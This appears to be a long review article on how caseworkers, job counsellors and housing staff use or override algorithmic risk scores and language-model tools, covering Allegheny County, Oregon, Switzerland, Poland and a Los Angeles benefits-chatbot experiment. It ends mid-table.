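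The researchers also tried to compare children in equal danger, regardless of their scores. Their measure of danger was whether a child left at home would be placed in foster care within six months. By this measure, Black children were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely than white children to be in an investigated referral before the launch, and 6.2 to 7.2 points more likely afterwards. If courts and caseworkers remove children without bias, the county still investigated Black families more often than white families whose children were in similar danger.

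Among 29 screeners who had worked both with and without the tool, the racial gap also varied much less from screener to screener after the tool was introduced. However, screeners needed only 20 referrals in each period to be included, so some of the earlier variation may have been chance.

### Workers compared with the algorithm alone

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions on children referred between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. Under that rule, 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers actually investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

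Workers departed from the algorithm in both directions:

| Percent of children in each group | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone would investigate | 71.0 | 50.9 |
| Workers closed these instead | −22.3 | −17.6 |
| Workers added these instead | +13.1 | +19.5 |
| Workers investigated | 61.8 | 52.8 |

The 19.5 percent follows from the paper's totals. Its text instead gives 29.5 percent, which is the share of white children whose cases both the workers and the algorithm would have closed. Only one other cut-off from 10 to 20 gives the algorithm a larger racial gap than 15 does, but the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off in that range.

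Four of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors interviewed said that they did not decide by race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was unintended. Five screeners considered race as a clue that a report or a record might be biased. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in but had not reported the family, and the screener thought this was because the boy was white.

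Careless decisions would also shrink the gap, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show better judgement. If workers had followed the algorithm in half of the cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have been 10 points, close to the real figure. To show that workers corrected a bias, researchers would need to know whether the Black children whose cases workers closed were safer than the white children whose cases workers added.

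The study also can't show whether introducing the tool narrowed the gap. A county that already has the tool can use the comparison of 20 and 9 points to judge what might happen if it stopped using human reviewers, but a county deciding whether to buy one needs to know what its workers would do without it. Workers could halve the algorithm's gap and still have a wider gap than before they had the tool.

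Cheng and colleagues give an earlier figure of 11.3 points, for January 2015 to July 2016, but they do not attribute the fall to the tool. The mix of referrals may have changed, and amendments to Pennsylvania's child protection law had taken effect at the end of 2014. The main comparison with the algorithm held up on updated data from the county, but some of the before-and-after results changed, as they report in their *Extended Analysis*.

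### Surveillance, poverty and the Associated Press investigation

Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) made the research widely known. The same Carnegie Mellon University team had calculated that the tool's scores flagged 32.5 percent of the Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of the white children. The county did not dispute the figures, but its human services director, Erin Dalton, called the research a hypothetical scenario far removed from how staff used the tool.

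Her reply is partly persuasive. The difference between 32.5 and 20.8 percent is a raw gap in recommendations, not in investigations. The percentages also come from corrected scores, some of which differed from those screeners saw before the county fixed its software fault. But the fault wasn't part of the tool's design, and if a county fixed such a fault and then strictly enforced the flags, the gaps in recommendations and investigations would be closer together. The county's web page on the tool describes it as still in use and lists a formal reply to the article, along with a statement by the Carnegie Mellon researchers about inaccuracies in the article.

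The gap in recommendations could reflect greater danger, closer surveillance or both. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research supporting each explanation. Several studies found that doctors are more likely to suspect abuse when an injured child is Black and to overlook it when the child is white. Other studies attribute most of the national difference in confirmed maltreatment to poverty and other risks that Black families face more often. In Michigan, Baron and co-authors found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference, so even a perfect screening tool would leave most of it.

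Low-income families face a related problem. Virginia Eubanks, who wrote a critical book on automated public services, points out that Allegheny County has extensive data on people who use public programmes and none on those who pay privately for drug treatment or counselling (WITF, 2021). In the Cheng study, six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had had contact with many public services, and too low if they had not.

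The county answered that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who received none. It also dropped data on welfare payments and food stamps from the second version of the model. Poverty can still influence the score because the model counts public mental health care, jail and past referrals, all of which are more common among poor families. Dalton told the Associated Press that the county was considering adding data from private insurers. This might make scores more comparable between rich and poor families, but the county would have to collect more information about families it knows little about.

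The Rittenhouse and Cheng studies cover only race, so they don't show whether the tool changed the gap between rich and poor families. In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills estimated that access to the score reduced gaps in later harm by race and by receipt of food stamps, but neither reduction was statistically significant on its own.

### More white families under investigation

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that opposes predictive models in child welfare, objects to how the gap narrowed. It quotes the county's 2019 evaluation, which found that the gap in case openings narrowed because the agency opened more cases on white children. The rate at which screeners sent Black children for investigation fell only slightly. NCCPR argues that fairness should mean treating Black families more like white families, rather than investigating and supervising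 more white ones.

The longer study gives a partial answer. In raw rates, the share of white referrals that the county investigated fell by 0.7 points after the launch, while the share of Black referrals fell by 4 points. Overall, the gap narrowed in the way NCCPR would prefer, mainly through a lower investigation rate for Black referrals. NCCPR's objection is stronger for the highest-risk referrals, because the tool mainly increased investigations there, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think that it added white families in particular.

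Whether that was harmful depends on how much danger the children were in. Among high-risk referrals of both races, fewer closed cases ended in a removal, which suggests that some of the added investigations reached children in danger. More investigations in this group also ended without a removal, though fewer ended with nothing confirmed. The researchers argue that a needless investigation does less harm than leaving a child in serious danger, and that services may help even when no removal follows. Parents who have been through a needless investigation may disagree, and the study has no data on how families experienced being investigated.

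NCCPR also doubts that the extra case openings show real need. Investigators don't see the score, but they know that the county's celebrated algorithm probably contributed to the decision to send them, which could make them reluctant to conclude that nothing is wrong. That reluctance could raise case openings generally, but it doesn't explain why they rose for white children in particular.

### The disability inquiry

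Some of the tool's inputs relate to the disabilities of children, parents and other household members. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes the group's audit with the American Civil Liberties Union. The auditors objected that some inputs mark a family as risky forever, with no way to clear its name. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, gives behavioural health records as an example because they often include disability status.

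According to Fortune (2023), the county replied that it used such data because they helped predict a child's removal, and that it knew of no concerns about them from earlier research or community feedback. Predictive value is a weak defence if agencies and courts have removed children from disabled parents too readily, because the model would then have learned that pattern. Dropping the inputs might not fix this, because other records of contact with services could stand in for them.

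Hospital staff apparently reported Andrew and Lauren Hackney after their baby became dehydrated and lost weight, and the county placed the baby in foster care. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which can affect her memory, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. They wondered whether their disabilities had influenced the decision, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. Their case can't settle that, because a screener might have sent an investigator to a dehydrated baby whatever the score, and the people who decided on the removal never saw the score.

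WESA (2023) reported that in October 2022 the Pittsburgh lawyer Robin Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. In March 2023 the Associated Press reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome.

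### Oregon's fairness correction and withdrawal

Oregon tried to correct its Safety at Screening Tool statistically. The tool, introduced in 2018, followed Allegheny's design but used only child welfare records. In 2019, Oregon's human services department explained that leaving out race would not be enough, because if Black children have more past reports than others, the number of reports already partly indicates race. The department instead set a different cut-off for each racial group, so the same predicted probability could produce different scores.

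It chose the cut-offs to make error rates more equal. Oregon DHS labels the groups with two-letter codes, whose likely meanings appear here. A false alarm is a high-risk label for a child who was not removed, and a missed case is a low-risk label for a child who was:

| Percent | False alarms, before | False alarms, after | Missed cases, before | Missed cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15 | 21 | 36 | 29 |
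| Hispanic | 19 | 21 | 29 | 27 |
| Native American | 34 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| White and Asian | 16 | 20 | 34 | 30 |

The correction mostly benefited Native American families, whose false alarm rate had been about twice that of the other groups. Accuracy fell slightly, from 81 to 79 percent. The correction also raised false alarms for Black children, who had started with the lowest rate, while reducing missed cases. Because errors are measured against actual removals, the correction could balance mistakes in predicting Oregon's decisions across groups without removing any bias from those decisions.

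In May 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press investigation, the department told staff that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that officials expected the replacement, the Structured Decision Making checklist, to make decisions better and more racially equitable. The department's spokesman declined to describe any disparities behind the change. He told Willamette Week (2022) that the change was unrelated to the media coverage and that the department had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process. California had also dropped a proposed statewide model after spending $195,273 on a project that raised concerns about racial equity.

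Oregon's decision is weak evidence about the tool's effect because the state gave no figures for the racial gap in investigations with or without the tool. Some Oregon counties may still use predictive models. In its account of the federal roundtable in December 2025, StateScoop listed Oregon among the states with counties that used them, but it did not report that the hotline tool had returned.

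## What happens when job counsellors and housing workers get recommendations?

Job counsellors in Switzerland and Poland responded to statistical tools in opposite ways. In a Swiss trial in 2005, counsellors who could see which programme a tool recommended for a client chose that programme no more often than colleagues who could not. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014 to 2019, counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 of its assignments in the early years. Teams in Larimer County did not follow the scores either, but Swiss clients did not measurably benefit. The Polish figure is an override rate, so it can't show what counsellors would have done without the tool.

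### Advice that Swiss counsellors rarely opened

Swiss counsellors can send jobseekers to a course or a subsidised job, and jobseekers who refuse lose benefit payments for a time. After several evaluations found that these programmes had small or negative effects, the government wanted to give places to the people who would gain most. Two earlier studies had found that counsellors chose programmes no more successfully than a random draw would have.

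Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, tested a tool called Statistically Assisted Programme Selection. Most employment tools estimate only how long a client will stay unemployed without help. The Swiss tool estimated what would happen under each option and recommended the best one:

r*(x) = arg maxᵣ E[Yʳ | X = x]

Here x is the client's characteristics, r is one of the options, and Yʳ is the number of months of stable employment in the next 12 months if the client starts that option now. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The researchers fitted the model to the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers from 2001 to 2003. For one client, the screen might show:

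| Option | Predicted months of stable employment |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer training | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language training | 4.1 |
| Subsidised employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The tool marked the statistically best options in green, in this case the first two, and the worst in red. When the estimates were too imprecise to separate the options, it could mark all of them green. The researchers advised counsellors to pick a green option, preferably the one with the highest number, but counsellors were free to choose any option.

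The trial ran from May or June to December 2005. The researchers randomly gave 146 counsellors access to the predictions and left 137 colleagues in the same offices without it. They randomised counsellors instead of clients because a counsellor who saw predictions for half of her clients might have applied what she learned to the other half. They left Geneva out of most of the analysis, since counsellors there hardly ever opened the tool and the two groups of clients were not comparable.

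Counsellors looked at the predictions at least once for 37 percent of the clients in the treated group. Twenty-one counsellors never looked at any. The software updated its predictions every two weeks, but counsellors made little use of the updates, and their interest declined over the months. They were more likely to look when a client had been unemployed several times in the previous two years.

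The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's clients, without showing them to anyone, which let them measure agreement in both groups. Within 90 days of the first prediction, counsellors with access had chosen the top recommendation for 12 percent of their clients and a green option of any kind for 29 percent. Both percentages were the same for counsellors without access.

These percentages cover about 31,500 clients, but they are less precise because the study randomised counsellors rather than individual clients. Randomising teams had the same effect in Douglas County. If the correlation between a counsellor's choices was 0.05, access could still have raised or lowered agreement by about 2 percentage points, which would be about 5 points among clients whose predictions counsellors viewed. Behncke and colleagues estimated the effect among these clients directly and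 found no significant increase in short-term agreement. Their only significant result was a decrease among new clients in Basel, which could easily be chance given how many groups they tested.

The control group's choices were very different from the tool's recommendations, so counsellors had not simply reached the same conclusions on their own. The researchers think counsellors either trusted their own experience more than the tool or feared that the government would later make it binding. In the 1990s, Canadian staff similarly feared that a planned support system would threaten their jobs, and their resistance was one of the main reasons Canada never used it.

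Counsellors may also have had a different goal. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40 percent of Swiss counsellors said their main aim was to improve the client's personal situation, 35 percent chose lasting reintegration, and 25 percent chose a rapid return to work. A counsellor who sends a client to a sheltered workplace to rebuild his confidence can believe a prediction that it will produce few months of employment within the year and still send him, because employment within the year is not her main aim. The Allegheny screeners similarly objected to the outcome their tool predicted.

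Because counsellors didn't follow the advice, the trial could not establish whether it was good. The researchers found no clear effect on employment, as expected given that the choice of programmes had not changed. They also describe a pilot in Michigan that offers some support for statistical targeting. Targeted referrals of welfare recipients led to higher employment than random referrals, at a reasonable cost. This would show that a model makes better referrals than a counsellor only if Michigan's counsellors did no better than chance.

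Larimer's teams appear to have made better choices without agreeing more with the score, and in principle Swiss counsellors could have done the same. But the Swiss counsellors consulted their tool in only about half as large a share of cases, which left it little chance to improve their judgement.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland introduced its tool in 2014 to make job centres distribute help more consistently. A counsellor completed a questionnaire of 24 questions for each unemployed person. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, education and time out of work, and the counsellor chose the others from fixed lists during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and the software combined the points into two scores, for the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work. These scores determined the profile:

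| Profile | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Job offers and a few other services, such as grants to start a business |
| II | People who need support | The full range of programmes |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few job centres offered |

The Polish tool sorted people into three profiles without estimating their chances of finding work. The labour ministry chose the formula and cut-offs so that about 60 percent of people would fall into profile II and 20 percent into each of profiles I and III, and later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent. The profiles therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget. In practice, only 2 to 5 percent of people were in profile I and around 30 percent in profile III, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*,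 an article by a researcher who had studied the tool.

Counsellors could change a client's profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to 2015 ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later research gives a less precise figure of below 4 percent. In the ministry's data, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so lack of awareness can't be the main reason changes were rare. At the 0.58 percent rate, a counsellor with 234 clients, the national average in 2014, would have changed one or two profiles.

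Many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool, even though staff rarely overrode it. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a ministry survey of 327 job centres from spring 2016. About 45 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80 percent wanted the rules changed. More than half found the system too inflexible, because the profile sometimes ruled out the help a client needed.

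### Decisions hidden in the answers

Polish counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they decided how to ask the questions and which answers to record. The ministry advised them not to show clients the list of possible answers, so that clients could not pick the ones that led to the profile they wanted. When a client said he would move abroad if the pay was good enough, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as willingness to move. Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

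Homelessness was not on the list of reasons a person might struggle to find work. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she recorded "too much competition" if the client's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score. So two counsellors could give the same client different profiles without either overriding the tool.

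Clients also influenced the result. The questionnaire began to circulate online, and Flaszyńska writes that some people who had registered only for health insurance gave answers that would put them in profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. Others misunderstood the questions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found such problems in most of the job centres it inspected and warned that they could put clients in the wrong profile.

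The profile probably changed the help people received, because the law tied programmes to it. Internships made up 9.9 percent of the recorded assistance for people in profile II and 0.8 percent for those in profile III. Some of this difference would have existed anyway, since people in profile III were often in poor health or lacked qualifications. Comparing people just on either side of the cut-off between the two profiles would isolate the tool's effect better. But if counsellors had adjusted answers to move certain clients across the cut-off, the two groups would not be alike. An unusually high number of scores just past it would indicate how often counsellors had done this.

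Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against parts of the scheme. Job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid, but counsellors no longer have to calculate a score, and the result no longer limits what they can offer. Researchers can use this change to study the effect of the old restriction. If internships rose much more after June 2019 among people who would have been in profile III than among those who would have been in profile II, the restriction had probably been keeping the profile III group out.

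### Sweden and Austria

Sweden requires counsellors to use its assessment tool but, unlike Poland, has not tied it to rigid categories of help. Counsellors have had to use the tool when they register a jobseeker since January 2012, according to Assadi and Lundin (2014) in *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken*. It was part of a new way of working that the government had ordered in response to rising long-term unemployment. According to *En profilfråga*, an interview study of the tool, it was also meant to make registration more uniform, so that similar jobseekers would get similar treatment.

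Requiring counsellors to run the tool addresses the most obvious problem in the Swiss trial, which was that they could leave it unopened. But it doesn't ensure that they take the result seriously. Allegheny's screeners also had to run their tool, and most said they did not consistently use the score.

Sweden has continued to develop its tool. In 2019 the government asked the employment agency how it could make assessments more accurate, more uniform and cheaper, and the agency's final report in October 2023 covered an improved statistical tool (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023). More uniform assessments would not by themselves show that the tool improves decisions, because assessments would also be uniform if every counsellor accepted the same bad recommendation.

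Austria's employment service planned to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. Like Poland, it planned to focus the more expensive help on the middle group, and it wanted counsellors to have the final say. The country's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before its planned national launch in January 2021, so it produced no record of overrides from routine national use to compare with Poland's.

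### Ranking people for scarce housing

Homelessness services often use tools to rank people for a small number of homes. One common tool in the United States is a vulnerability questionnaire. A worker asks how long the person has been homeless and about their health, drug use and experience of violence, then adds points for signs of vulnerability. People with higher scores move up the queue for supported housing. Someone who doesn't want to tell a stranger about an addiction may get a low score, even if their need is great.

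The Allegheny Housing Assessment, introduced by the county in 2020, relies mainly on government records instead. Its models estimate how likely a person is to suffer certain harms over the next year if they remain homeless, using events such as a psychiatric hospital stay or a jail booking. Using records avoids some of the difficulties with personal questions but brings back the problems of record-based scores in child protection, such as missing records for people who have just moved to the area.

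Staff can influence or override a ranking at several stages. With a questionnaire, they can affect the total score by how they ask the questions and record the answers, as Polish counsellors did. After the ranking, they may find that a person doesn't meet the conditions for a particular home, or argue at a meeting that somebody lower on the list needs it more. The person at the top may also turn the offer down, so the home can go to somebody else even when staff agree with the ranking.

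Little is known about how often housing staff depart from these rankings, and any published rate would depend on whether the agency counted homes or people. If 100 people are waiting for ten homes, and staff give eight homes to people in the top ten and two to people further down, they have departed from the ranking for 20 percent of the homes. But only four of the 100 people have a different outcome, the two who lost a home and the two who gained one, so an agency that counts people could report a rate of 4 percent. The lower rate would make the tool appear to have far more influence on staff decisions.

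An override rate for housing would also need to separate workers' judgement from eligibility rules. If a home is reserved for veterans, skipping a higher-ranked non-veteran doesn't mean the worker disagrees with the tool about that person's need. Agencies could record a reason for each skip, as long as this isn't so tedious that staff stop skipping people they should skip.

### Why did the Swiss ignore the advice and the Poles accept it?

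In both countries, counsellors mostly did what took the least effort. A Swiss counsellor could ignore the tool by not opening a web page. A Polish counsellor had to complete the questionnaire, and the profile then stood unless she changed it and typed a justification. The two systems also differed in other ways that could explain the contrast:

| | Switzerland | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Predictions for every option | One profile |
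| If the counsellor did nothing | The advice had no effect | The profile stood |
| Monitoring | Researchers recorded who opened the predictions | The ministry could see every changed profile |
| Eligibility for programmes | Unaffected | Depended on the profile |

The effort of changing a category cannot be the whole explanation, because Allegheny's staff also had to justify overrides in writing and still made many of them. One difference is that Allegheny's screeners spent at least half an hour on a typical referral, while the average Polish interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. A written justification that took three minutes would have lengthened the average Polish interview by more than half.

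Lack of time doesn't always lead workers to accept a tool's output. Swiss counsellors were busy too, with a median of 163 clients during the trial, and a busy counsellor has a reason not to open an optional tool. Time pressure probably makes workers more likely to do whatever is easiest. This fits the evidence from both countries, but workload wasn't randomly assigned in either.

An override could also create more work later. Some Polish counsellors saw people in profile III only twice a year, but people in profile II as often as once a week. One said of her profile III clients, "I don't have to take care of them". Moving a client from profile III to profile II would have meant more appointments, with no guarantee of a place on a programme. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had received a place. Job centres also earned bonuses when more of their participants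 found work, so managers had a reason to save places for clients with better prospects.

Most of the evidence about monitoring comes from Polish staff. The software warned them that it recorded every change of profile. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mainly to a lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the tool but reluctant to correct it openly, and who sometimes worked around it instead. The paper links this reluctance to policy and to the way job centres were organised.

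Recording what workers do is probably not enough to change it. The Swiss tool recorded every time a counsellor opened a prediction, yet counsellors did not read the predictions for most clients. The researchers used the log to study the trial, whereas Polish counsellors could expect the ministry or a supervisor to ask about an override. In Allegheny County, monitoring put some staff under pressure to agree with the tool, but overrides remained common. Monitoring may therefore affect decisions most when workers have little time to prepare to defend them.

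The link between profiles and eligibility explains why the Polish tool mattered to clients, but it is a weaker explanation for why counsellors accepted its results. A counsellor who thinks a profile will deny her client useful help has more reason to change it than she would if it were only advice. But the law let job centres offer people in profile I some of the help meant for profile II, so counsellors could sometimes get around the restriction without changing the profile.

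In American unemployment offices, a tool determines who gets access to employment services and leaves staff almost no choice. Since 1994, states have ranked new benefit claimants by their predicted chance of using up their benefits, then automatically referred those at the top to the services until the places ran out. A randomised study in Kentucky that Behncke and colleagues cite found that the system shortened time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. A tool can therefore have a substantial effect when agencies act on its output automatically, but this result doesn't show that the ranking picked the right people, because the services, or the obligation to attend them, could have had the same effect on people lower down the list.

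*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool in the Journal of European Social Policy, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as factors that shape how well frontline staff can oversee an automated system. It responds to earlier research that concentrated on the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. The Polish case supports this broader view, since a counsellor may see that a profile is wrong and still have good practical reasons to leave it unchanged. But a study of one national tool can't establish how much each factor contributes.

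Differences between job centres could help test whether workload explains how often counsellors changed profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while counsellors in others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. The law, the questionnaire and the on-screen warning were the same everywhere, so they can't account for these differences. Researchers could compare override rates across the roughly 340 job centres with the number of clients per counsellor. Much higher override rates at centres with fewer clients per counsellor would support the workload explanation, although managers at those centres may also have been more willing to let counsellors disagree with the profile.

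## What happens when a language model drafts the notes or suggests the answer?

A language model can influence a caseworker's decision without recommending anything, because it selects the facts she reads. She can compare a risk score with the family's file, but a summary often replaces the file, and if she reads only the summary, she can't tell what it leaves out. Researchers know much less about how these tools affect decisions than about how risk scores do. One randomised experiment measured how a chatbot's suggestions changed caseworkers' answers, but only to test questions about imaginary clients. The main studies of machine-written notes and summaries measured time, satisfaction or the text itself, not what happened to clients.

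### From the conversation to the signed record

Some British councils use Magic Notes, a tool from the company Beam. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for Social Work England, the profession's regulator, describes the tool. A social worker records a meeting on her phone. The software transcribes the conversation and can then write a summary or an assessment, recommend follow-up actions and draft letters. She and her manager have to check the documents for accuracy.

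Something can go wrong at each step, and some errors are much harder to notice than others:

| Step | Possible error | How the worker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A gesture or a frightened look leaves no trace | Remember the meeting |
| Transcript | The software mishears a word or confuses two speakers | Listen to the recording again |
| Summary | The model drops a fact or softens it | Read the whole transcript |
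| Suggested action | The action makes sense only if the summary is right | Go back to what the client said |
| Edit and signature | The worker or manager approves the error | Compare the record with later evidence |

Social workers with experience of such tools told Haider and colleagues that their main concern was that the tools could not detect "something not said".

A false statement in a summary is usually easier to find than an omission. Suppose a visit produces 200 facts and the summary contains 20. The worker can check those 20, but to find out whether the summary left out something important, she has to go through the other 180, which is the work the agency bought the tool to avoid. Her memory helps if she was at the visit. Her manager, a judge or the family's next caseworker can't rely on memory, and when a model summarises ten years of old notes, perhaps nobody remembers the events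 they describe.

Forms are easier to check because missing information leaves an empty box. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a tool that searches an organisation's databases and fills in a benefits application while the caseworker talks to the client. The caseworker then corrects and approves the form. She may overlook a wrong entry, but she will probably notice if the tool left out the client's income.

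### Does a benefits chatbot raise accuracy by 40 percent?

The form-filling tool comes from Nava Labs, the philanthropically funded division of a company that builds technology for American government programmes. Nava Labs also developed a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*, the chatbot improved "decision accuracy by about 40 percent" in an evaluation with 125 caseworkers. In the original experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), the caseworkers answered a quiz and made no decisions about clients. Their average accuracy rose from 49 percent to 70 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points, or 44 percent in relative terms.

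The researchers ran the experiment from May to July 2025 with caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Government staff decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, under California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers chose topics on which state agencies often make mistakes, and at least two specialists in auditing SNAP cases confirmed the correct answer to each question.

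Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one, and the researchers varied at random how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21. They had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. For each question, experts helped them pick the most helpful correct suggestion and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong one. The scores were:

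| Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% | | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8.1 | 16% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24.2 | 49% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27.3 | 56% |
| All with suggestions | 94 | 70.4% | 21.4 | 44% |

The 44 percent is an average over chatbots of very different quality, and more than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions got them from an almost perfect chatbot. It does not measure the effect of Nava's actual chatbot, which got 76 to 82 percent of the questions in these quizzes right. In a test of 89 questions, that chatbot answered 85 percent correctly when they were multiple choice, but only 76 percent when the same questions were open-ended, which is closer to what a caseworker would type.

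The researchers asked everyone in the experiment not to use outside help such as Google. In an office, a caseworker who is unsure about a rule can look it up, so the chatbot's advantage over normal practice may be smaller. The caseworkers in the experiment also didn't have to write their own prompts, which takes time and can lead to worse answers.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), Nava's own account of the evaluation, adds that such tools particularly help newer staff. The published paper gives little support for this, since years of experience were only weakly associated with accuracy.

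### When the suggestion was wrong

Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. To measure it, Gosciak and colleagues used the 35 questions for which they had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, and sorted them by how well the comparison group had done. The first three columns of figures show the share of caseworkers who answered correctly:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
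|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. If a chatbot is right with probability p, caseworkers who use it score pC + (1 − p)W on average, where C is their score with a correct suggestion and W their score with a wrong one. This equals N, their score without suggestions, when

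p = (N − W) / (C − W)

On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps, because caseworkers without one did little better than guessing. On easy questions, a chatbot that is right less than about 81 percent of the time makes caseworkers less accurate. These thresholds are rough, partly because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted the questions by the comparison group's scores, so luck will have made the easy ones look a little too easy and the hard ones a little too hard. This exaggerates both the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones.

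Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong risk scores because they could open files that contradicted the scores. The benefits caseworkers had only their own knowledge to rely on, and most disregarded it even on questions that similar caseworkers usually answered correctly.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those given almost perfect suggestions scored 76 percent, but would have scored at least 96 percent if they had always followed them. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and expect it to become the bigger problem as chatbots improve.

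Caseworkers probably made both kinds of mistake because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They said they followed about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Training them to trust the chatbot more would therefore help only if the chatbot were accurate. The researchers suggest showing caseworkers the chatbot's estimated accuracy or quoting the relevant rule word for word, so that they can check the answer. That would take time, and the chatbot saved almost none in the experiment, where the median caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question with suggestions and 38 without.

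Good suggestions have no effect if caseworkers don't ask for them. Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. The evidence on whether it eased their work was inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey. Nava reports that some caseworkers forgot about the tool between cases, thought they already knew the answer, or worried that its rules were out of date. The Swiss job counsellors who left their optional tool unopened also lost interest over time.

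### Tracking a family's progress in Canada

Some agencies want a language model to read case notes as well as write them. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that thought some families stayed under its supervision for too long. Its caseworkers write a service plan with each family, listing activities such as "acquire effective methods for controlling his anger", and then write notes on every visit and call. The researchers wanted to know whether software could use these notes to show if a family was making progress on its plan.

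The researchers had 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases closed by June 2025. Using BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings, they found that plans and notes shared most of their themes, including parenting, mental health, custody and school. They then used Llama 3.1, a small Meta model from 2024 that runs on a local computer, to label the themes in individual notes. In the longest cases, notes about health and legal trouble outside the plan became more common over time. This is useful for understanding why cases last so long, but two of the researchers only spot-checked some of the theme labels, so there is no figure for the labels' accuracy.

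The researchers tested the second task, deciding whether a note was relevant to the family's plan, much more thoroughly. The model summarised each note and then answered yes or no. The first author read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases, consulted two colleagues from the agency about the ambiguous ones, and compared her labels with the model's using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of notes on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The published error rates also imply what share of the notes each of them considered relevant:

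| Length of case | Kappa | Relevant, researcher | Relevant, model |
|---|---|---|---|
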